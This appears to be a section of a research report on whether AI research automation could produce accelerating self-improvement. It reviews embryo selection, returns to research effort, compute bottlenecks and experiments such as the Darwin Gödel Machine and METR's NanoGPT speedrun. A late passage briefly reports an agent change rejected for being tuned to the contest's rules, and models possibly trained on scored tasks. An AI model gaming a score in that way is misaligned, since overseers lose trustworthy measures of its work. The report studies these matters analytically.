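Selection intensity is how far the best of a group is above its average, in standard deviations. For the best of ten it is about 1.54. The score's accuracy has to be measured within families, because the embryos are siblings. A score can predict differences between strangers partly because their parents raised them differently, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the calculation needs only the variation within a family and the score's accuracy within it.

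*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* evaluates a genetic score from Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. Among unrelated people in Britain, the score accounted for 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test, while earlier scores had accounted for at most 10%. The researchers also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain and 736 pairs in the United States. They corrected for measurement error, because brief tests are unreliable, and found a within-family accuracy of about 0.45. This means that if one sibling's genetic score is one standard deviation higher than the other's, that sibling's ability is on average 0.45 standard deviations higher, or nearly 7 IQ points.

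Genetic scores vary less among siblings than in the whole population, by a factor of about 0.71 if parents do not choose each other for similar genes. On the IQ scale, that makes the spread 10.6 points instead of 15. For ten embryos, the calculation is:

1.54 × 10.6 × 0.45 = about 7.3 IQ points

Adding embryos helps less and less. Five would give about 5.5 points, a hundred about 12 and a thousand about 15.

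These figures are probably too optimistic for actual parents. Without the correction for measurement error, the British accuracy is 0.355 and the gain from ten embryos is 5.8 points. Herasight has kept the details of its score secret, so outsiders cannot check the claimed accuracy. The researchers say their main conclusions also hold for a score built from public data. Herasight's score predicts less well for people without European ancestry. It kept 66% of its predictive strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, although the East Asian sample was small.

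Many embryos are also lost during IVF. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern using data from 2016 and 2017, notes that patients typically have around five embryos, and that the best one may fail to implant. Selecting from ten embryos would in theory gain about 3 points, but the gain fell to 0.39 or 0.68 points when Gwern modelled two real groups of patients. If losses reduced the 7.3 points by the same proportion, parents could expect a gain of between 1 and 2 points.

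Even a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 7.3 points, people above 145 would become about four times as common. But if parents used selection for only 1% of births, and were otherwise typical, the number of such people would grow by only about 3%, and most of the next generation's researchers would have been born without selection.

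### Repeated selection in cell cultures

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed these possibilities in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), before anyone had a useful genetic score for intelligence. They expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), reports that in their simulation of 10 million couples, choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points. The formula gives the same number if the spread is 7.5 points and the genetic score is perfectly accurate. The best score now available would therefore give a little under two thirds of that gain, before any losses in IVF.

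Shulman and Bostrom thought that much larger changes would be possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos, from which it could choose again. They assumed that the eggs and sperm would mature within six months, so ten rounds might take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten generations of ordinary parents.

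If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115. At the 7.3 points per round from today's score, they would add 73. The real gains would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation in the original donors. Researchers also estimated the variants' effects in people within the existing range of ability, and nobody knows whether those effects still add up in an embryo with far more of the favourable variants than any person has ever had. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove harmful genes, and the children would be less closely related to the parents who raise them.

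The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is producing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Gwern thought the whole procedure might not be feasible for decades, so its gains are much more speculative than those from choosing among ten embryos.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Yudkowsky's first example of the loop was a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. In trials, these devices have mostly restored lost abilities. Implants have let paralysed people move a cursor, control a robotic arm and turn attempted speech into words on a screen. Regaining speech does not make a patient a better thinker than she was before her illness.

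The feedback loop would require implants that make healthy people better at research, but trials have produced no good evidence that they do. According to the reading group's notes, Bostrom doubted that interfaces would help healthy people much. Healthy people can already take in text and pictures faster than they can understand them, so a faster connection to a computer would not speed up understanding. An implant that improved memory or reasoning would be more useful, but to build one, engineers would need to know far more about how the brain remembers and reasons.

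Even a successful implant would improve slowly, since each new design needs surgery and then time for doctors to see whether it is safe. But unlike genetic selection, implants could help people who are already adults.

### A human generation against a training run

A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 might start doing research around 2052. If she and her colleagues then improve the selection method, the children who benefit will need another 25 years or so to grow up. Repeated selection in cell cultures does not remove this delay. Even if ten rounds took only five years, the resulting children would still need about 25 years to grow up and start doing research, so all ten rounds would count as one cycle of the feedback loop, lasting about 30 years.

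An AI model can start work as soon as it is trained, and a hundred training runs of three months each fit into 25 years. If each new model were only 1% better at AI research than the last, the hundredth would be about 2.7 times as good as the starting point. Developers also need time to find and test improvements, but even one new model a year would mean 25 cycles per human generation.

The human loop is very unlikely to keep pace with an AI loop with even modest gains, because by the time the first children from today's embryo selection finish university, people will have had decades to improve AI by other means. The human loop could still matter if AI progress stopped.

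### Why IQ points run out

For now, embryo selection might create a gap of 1 to 7 IQ points between a chosen child and the sibling who would have been picked at random. If families repeated it for four generations and the gains added up, the gap after a century would be 4 to 29 points. Repeated selection in cell cultures could in theory one day add 70 points or more, but IQ points start to lose their meaning for gains that large.

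An IQ score is a ranking among people. Test makers give the same questions to a large sample of people, put the results in order and fit them to a bell curve. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, and 145 means better than all but 1 in 740. A score of around 195 is a rank of 1 in 8 billion, roughly the highest of anyone alive. A score of 300 would be a rank in a population far larger than any that has ever existed, and test makers could not use any sample of people to work out which questions such a mind should be able to answer.

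IQ points also aren't units of ability in the way that kilograms are units of weight. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. The difference between 100 and 115 is as large on the bell curve as the difference between 145 and 160, but we can't infer from this how many more problems the higher scorer can solve in each case. The scale also has no place for a chimpanzee at its lower end. Nor does it measure differences in number, since a million copies of one AI system would each get the same score as a single copy.

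## What past research says about returns to effort

Whether a feedback loop in AI research would accelerate depends on the return to research, λ/β. Most of the evidence on that return comes from past technologies that people improved. The usual estimate divides the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If a technology improves by 20% a year while the number of researchers rises by 10% a year, the return is about 2, so the technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles. This estimate is exact only if both have grown at steady percentage rates for a long time.

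Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, is the best-known case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the industry has fallen by about 6.8% a year, and at that rate an 18-fold fall takes about 42 years. The return is then:

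- doublings of density: 42 years ÷ 2 years = 21
- doublings of the number of researchers: log₂(18) = about 4.2
- return to research: 21 ÷ 4.2 = 5

Each doubling of density therefore took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If chips twice as dense could run twice as many automated researchers, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed, and progress would speed up. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, but the return can still be far above 1.

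The return looks much lower in the economy as a whole. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States from 1948 to 2014. Productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and equipment, grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%. The ratio is 0.27, so doubling productivity took about 13 times as much research effort.

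The choice of units explains part of the difference. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. It finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes many more researchers than going from one to two, and it objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the return of 5, which depends on measuring chips by density. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its density, the same history would give a return of 2.5. For an AI feedback loop, the right unit is the amount of useful AI research that a technology makes possible, which nobody has measured over decades.

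Effort is just as hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the effort behind chess programs should include only the people working on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrower group often grows much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, so the choice can change the estimated return severalfold.

The American figures also provide little evidence that the measured research caused the growth. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three would. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that the measured effort had no effect. This is more likely because the measure misses much of the research that mattered than because research was useless, but either way the ratio of 0.27 is not very reliable.

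### Chess programs, image recognition and other software

Software is closer to the AI case, and chess has the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program that its contributors update frequently. Erdil and colleagues measured how much less computation it needed over time to play equally well, and measured effort by the number of tests completed per day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a simple estimate of 2.4 for the return to effort.

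They then fitted Jones's equation to all 255 efficiency measurements, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a small neural network. The estimated return fell to 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simple division had overstated the return because it treats all of the progress as a result of growth in testing. Even a constant amount of testing would have improved the program over those years, and dividing that progress by zero growth would have given an infinite return.

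A return of 0.83 is below the acceleration threshold of 1, but the margin of error includes 1. Contributors may also have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, in which case some of the effort was a result of progress as well as a cause of it.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of improvement over periods of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by how many people had published papers on each subject. Because they had so little data, they started with a deliberately wide range for the return, about 0.03 to 37, and calculated how far the evidence narrowed it.

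| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of the return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

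All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The SAT solver estimate also relies on one of the roughest inputs, a two-year doubling time inferred from the pace of Moore's law and a general remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The intervals are valid only if Jones's equation holds and counting authors measures effort well, so the real uncertainty is greater.

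Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use these estimates to argue that the return for AI software is probably above 1. They rely most on image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's AI, and mention a preliminary, internal analysis by Epoch AI in which the return for language models was at least as high. They also argue that efficiency figures leave out much of the progress. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it far more useful but not necessarily cheaper to train.

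The image recognition figure measures how efficiently developers can train a system, which is not quite what Eth and Davidson need. The number of automated researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how efficiently the system runs. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this and reply that developers can use the computing power saved in training to build a larger and more capable system instead.

They illustrate the stakes by supposing that AI has taken over all the research and software is doubling in capacity every month. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These examples leave out the duplicated effort represented by λ.

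Agreement between papers on this subject may not be independent evidence. A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, builds on Eth and Davidson's work. Both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024, so an error in those estimates would affect both.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

For language models, even how fast the technology improves is disputed. The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of models by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so algorithmic efficiency almost tripled each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

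Other estimates go up to 10 times a year, mostly because they count more than Ho's figure, which covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, give it tools and let it reason at length before it answers. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process, one from 2025 of 3.5 times a year and one from 2026 of 10 times a year. By a 2025 estimate, a single change, the move to models that reason at length, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although such models cost more to run.

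Estimates also differ in what they hold fixed. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the price of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year, but some of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settle on efficiency doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year.

The rate of progress also depends on the task. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures come from short periods, and such rates are unlikely to continue for years.

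Other estimates are lower. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that in Ho's data, models with better algorithms also tended to use more computation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten and lower the rate to about 2x per year. Estimates for the most recent years are especially uncertain because little data is available on the computation used to train models since 2024.

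Cunningham and colleagues use such rates to estimate the return to effort. They count both staff and experimental computing as research effort. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, so they assume that effort triples each year. If efficiency also triples, the return is 1, which is the threshold. The return would be 2.1 if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and 0.6 if it only doubled. The calculation mixes periods, because the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 while the staff figures start in 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, the true return was higher.

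### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The number of automated researchers could grow very quickly, but each would then have a smaller share of the chips for experiments. Suppose a team has to choose among ten ways of training a model and has many researchers but too few chips to try all ten. It could use more thinking in place of computing power, by studying earlier results to rule out seven methods and running small trials of the other three. But if the differences between the methods show up only in full-size training runs, the team would still need the chips for those runs.

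The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company increases its computing per employee by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose researchers and computing matter equally at first, and a company then hires 100 times as many researchers without buying any chips. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its effort slightly less than doubles, and even infinitely many researchers would only double it.

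Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their model, if σ is below 1, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips cannot produce explosive growth unless ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, even a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to produce explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

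Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. The price of computing had fallen steeply relative to wages, and the companies had responded by increasing computing per employee even more steeply. This suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

The result reversed when they counted experiments instead. An experiment at nearly the size of the latest model takes more computation as models grow, so they divided each company's research computing by the computation it used to train its models. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ, which in theory cannot be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computation had become cheaper, but models had grown so quickly that these experiments had become more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies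 still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without them.

Neither result is strong. If the version with raw computing power were right, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The version with full-size experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data could hardly show companies running fewer experiments as they became more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used only 10% of the computing for research and development and experiments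 used the other 90%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry that limited computing power will hold back research by arguing that better algorithms also make experiments need less of it, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds if small experiments are informative enough. It fails if researchers need experiments as large as the latest training run, because a fixed set of chips can run only the same number of those, however good the algorithms are. An AI that was better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones would reduce this problem. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at such predictions as fixed in their estimates.

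### Progress that depends on scale

Small experiments may be a poor guide to the improvements that have mattered most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace Ho's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They changed the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested accounted for a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Adding published estimates for other inventions raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below Ho's estimate.

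They found a likely explanation by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, beat the LSTM by a wider margin the more computation both used. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continued up to the computing budget of a typical notable model in 2023, an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. In 2022, developers also adopted a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more training text, which made training another 3.7 times as efficient at that scale.

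By this reconstruction, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings. Training runs as small as those in the experiments gained perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring in that time.

These results suggest that growing computing budgets produced part of the measured progress in algorithms. The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and had reached several hundredfold by 2023 as budgets grew. If hardware stops growing, this source of progress stops too. Estimates of the return to research therefore use a rate of efficiency growth that is too high for an AI feedback loop running on fixed chips, and a historical return of 1 could mean a return below 1 for software alone.

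Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure can be misleading. Suppose companies keep training Transformers with one improvement that always halves the computation they need, and their budgets keep growing. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

Fixed hardware would also make discoveries harder, because an important new method may look unremarkable in small tests, or even worse than the old one. But today's hardware is already enormous in scale, so even if it stopped growing now, automated researchers who found another invention like the Transformer could immediately use its full advantage at that scale. They would lose the further gains that come from growing computing budgets, and they might have to use scarce computing power on large tests to recognise the invention.

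The exact figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and used a tiny fraction of the computation of a leading 2023 model. With better settings, the LSTM might have fallen behind more slowly. The study also ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most of the recent work on training by trial and error, which could depend on scale to a different degree.

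### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects that the singularity hypothesis assumes a long period of accelerating growth, a strong assumption that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Growth in most fields does not accelerate for long, and the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found is a reason to expect growth to slow instead.

Falling productivity per researcher is not enough on its own to determine whether recursive self-improvement would speed up or slow down. In all the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, the supply of researchers depended on schools and budgets, but if AI did all the research, that supply would grow as the technology improved. Research productivity behind Moore's law fell 18-fold, and a workforce that doubled each time chip density doubled would have more than made up for the decline.

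Acceleration also doesn't have to last long to matter. Cunningham and colleagues say that even a temporary period of self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. In Eth and Davidson's example with a return of 0.7, software improves 30-fold in under a year without accelerating. Kremer's history of population offers a precedent for long acceleration, although that feedback loop eventually ended.

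These replies show that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, but they do not supply the evidence Thorstad asks for. Forecasting an explosion requires evidence that the return will stay above 1 through many doublings. The best-measured software case has a central estimate below 1, the estimate for image recognition could be above or below 1, and all of the estimates are averages over past periods. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good reason to reject confident predictions of an explosion, but a much weaker reason to be confident that there will not be one.

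### From human researchers to automated ones

To use historical data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that existing discoveries make further progress easier or harder in the same way whoever does the work. The second assumption is plausible for some obstacles. For example, once the easy improvements to a training method have been found, only harder ones remain for both people and AI. Past research can therefore give a rough idea of how quickly progress in a field gets harder, and it shows that fields differ greatly.

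Past research is much less useful for predicting what happens when only one input grows. AI companies have added people and chips together, so the record contains no period in which the research workforce grew a thousandfold while computing power stood still. A software intelligence explosion would require that, and neither λ nor σ can safely be extrapolated that far.

Adding copies of an AI researcher could also bring higher or lower returns than adding people. When a field expands, it may have to hire less able researchers, so doubling the headcount less than doubles the talent. Copies of the best AI researcher would all be equally good, but they might all overlook the same idea. We can't tell from past data on people which effect is larger.

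Historical returns also don't show which research tasks AI can take over, because people did all the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats that question separately from the efficiency of AI labour.

Better evidence would require experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. They suggest using AI labour because human researchers would be expensive. This would also measure the returns to AI researchers' work, which are the returns in question. A cheaper but weaker option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

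## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

Historically, researchers, chips and ideas all grew together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. A controlled test can show what an AI system contributes because it fixes the task, the starting point and the comparison. Since 2024, researchers have had AI systems speed up training code, rewrite their own programs and attempt whole research projects. Most of these tests measure a single round of improvement, but a feedback loop requires each round to help with the next.

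### Single and compounding improvements

An AI system that speeds up some code may or may not lead to further improvements. The gain compounds only if it makes the system, or its successor, better at finding further gains, as when a blacksmith forges a better hammer and uses it to forge a better one still.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, turns this into a criterion. A system achieves a "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work to make another improvement of similar size, or makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. He uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems, which is a stricter definition than the one in this report.

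The natural test is to give the old and new systems the same starting code and budget, and see which improves the code more. If the new one does, the changes that produced it also made it better at improving code. Progress may still slow, because in practice the new system starts where the old one stopped. Suppose a system makes a program 20% faster in a week. Its successor is better at research and could have made the original program 30% faster in the same time, but it finds only another 10% in the version it inherits.

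Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that capability growth becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, although they think the figure has been rising.

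### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

The cheapest way to build a self-improving system is to let it rewrite its scaffold, because this doesn't require training a new model. In an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program used a language model to write other programs, and the system revised the first program based on how well the others performed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, object that a system that is good at the tasks in such setups is not always good at improving itself. They therefore used programming tasks, since an agent that rewrites its own code is programming.

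Their system takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes out. It starts with a simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has four steps:

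1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were practical, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

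A comparison run is more informative than the scores. The original agent made all the modifications in that run, so no improvement could help with later ones. Gains in that run came early and soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving, which is evidence of feedback. However, Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent very simple, so there was much to gain by catching up with better designs. The best agent ended roughly level with the best open-source agent that people had built for SWE-bench.

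Gains in such a system have to level off if the model stays the same. Suppose the model can fix a certain bug in 30% of its attempts. A scaffold that makes three attempts and always recognises a correct fix raises the success rate to 66%, and ten attempts raise it to 97%. More attempts will not help with a bug the model can never fix. Once the scaffold gets the model to solve nearly everything it can, little is left to gain, and the same model also has to think of the next modification. Zhang and colleagues agree that the underlying model limits their system. When they put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent they had found, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% with the original scaffold. The better model raised the limit, but Anthropic had trained it without any contribution from the agent.

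Later systems try to select directly for improvements that compound. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an agent with a mediocre score can be worth keeping if its descendants do well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed procedure for turning test results into an instruction for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its agents first improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, then took on the unrelated task of producing agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved agents produced better graders than the initial ones did, and nearly all of the advantage came from the improved procedure for making changes. Among other things,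 the agents had added a memory that lasted between rounds and a way of tracking which changes had worked.

This result comes closer than a rising benchmark score does to showing improvement in the ability to improve. But the language models were again frozen and the tasks fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

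In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further proposals. The company used it to improve chip designs and training code for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Scaffolding experiments leave these parts of the loop unchanged. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class AlphaEvolve with the systems that search for changes that raise an automatic score.

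AlphaEvolve can help improve the model it uses. A faster training program lets Google train a better Gemini on the same chips, and a better Gemini might propose better programs. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much each gain adds to the next model's ability. By the conversion that Forethought uses, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If each change AlphaEvolve found raised training efficiency by 5%, it would take about 140 of them, compounded, to produce that increase.

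To find out whether the gains compound, Google would have to run AlphaEvolve on the same problems with two Gemini models, one trained with AlphaEvolve's improvements and one trained without them. A gain of 5% would probably make too small a difference to detect.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Neither system shows how the cost of AI's work compares with the cost of people's work. METR (2026) made that comparison in July using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. People made almost all of these improvements, although METR counted four recent records credited to AI agents by April.

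METR first estimated how much work people's progress had taken. Two of the most active contributors said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken them about 142 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its estimates up because they were lower than the contributors'. METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, since it leaves out time spent thinking and talking about the speedrun in general, which one contributor put at around 500 hours.

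METR then gave six models the code of record 78, from March 2026, which already trained the model in under 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on chips for its experiments. When METR timed the results again, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

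METR summarises such results in an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. For Opus 4.8 the horizon was $3,300, with which a person would achieve a speed-up of about 1.3%. With the full $10,000, people would be expected to achieve about 4%, well over twice what the agent achieved.

The horizon is sensitive to the uncertain estimate of human costs:

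| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Under any of these assumptions, the horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a less wasteful set-up would have found much larger speed-ups.

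How quickly returns decline matters more for the feedback loop than the exact horizon. People's returns barely declined, as a 1% speed-up required about as much labour when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes. In Jones's equation this means β was close to zero over one doubling of speed, though METR doubts that it would stay there over a wider range. The agents' returns on the same problem fell quickly. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples faster and more cheaply than a person, but a second agent of the same kind has none left within reach. If that is right, returns estimated from human research could badly overstate what many copies of one AI system would achieve.

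It also means that extending the agents' reach would matter more than adding agents. METR did not test the newest models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest, Fable 5 and Opus 5 took the top two places, ahead of Opus 4.8. METR's horizons are therefore probably too low for the best current systems.

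### From 3x to 52x

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a similar task. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

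The starting code explains much of the contrast with METR's 1.5%. Anthropic's code leaves a lot of room for improvement, while contributors to the speedrun had already removed most of the obvious waste from theirs. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and does not represent a real speed-up in training. The human figure also doesn't show how far people would get with more time. The speedrun's contributors reached a 33-fold gain in what METR estimates was about 1,650 hours.

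Comparing Claude models with one another is safer, because they all start from the same code. Newer models are clearly much better at this kind of optimisation. A compounding loop requires this, but it also requires older models to have done enough of the work on newer ones to account for the improvement. The test can't show that, because people, chips and data contributed to Mythos Preview too.

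### Why easily checked tasks make AI look better

In all the tests so far, a computer can score each attempt. This suits AI systems well, because an agent can make a change, measure the result and try again hundreds of times without getting tired. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the speedrun code, mostly by adjusting the same few settings.

Trying so many variants also creates false gains. If timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and an agent times 650 useless variants once each, the fastest will look about 0.6% faster than the original. METR therefore ran every promising solution at least 40 more times.

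Some of the real gains were not very useful either. The maintainer of the speedrun judged that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to merge, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected one that ended training as soon as a measurement reached the target, because it was tuned too closely to the rules of the contest. He called GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data the "coolest one".

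Developers can also train their models on tasks with automatic scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on the speedrun. When METR started some agents from a much older record, the models had already learned later improvements, and one proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements". METR excluded those runs from its results and found no sign that any model had learned of improvements made after record 78.

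Above all, people choose a problem worth solving and a score that represents success before an agent starts on such a task. In another experiment Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

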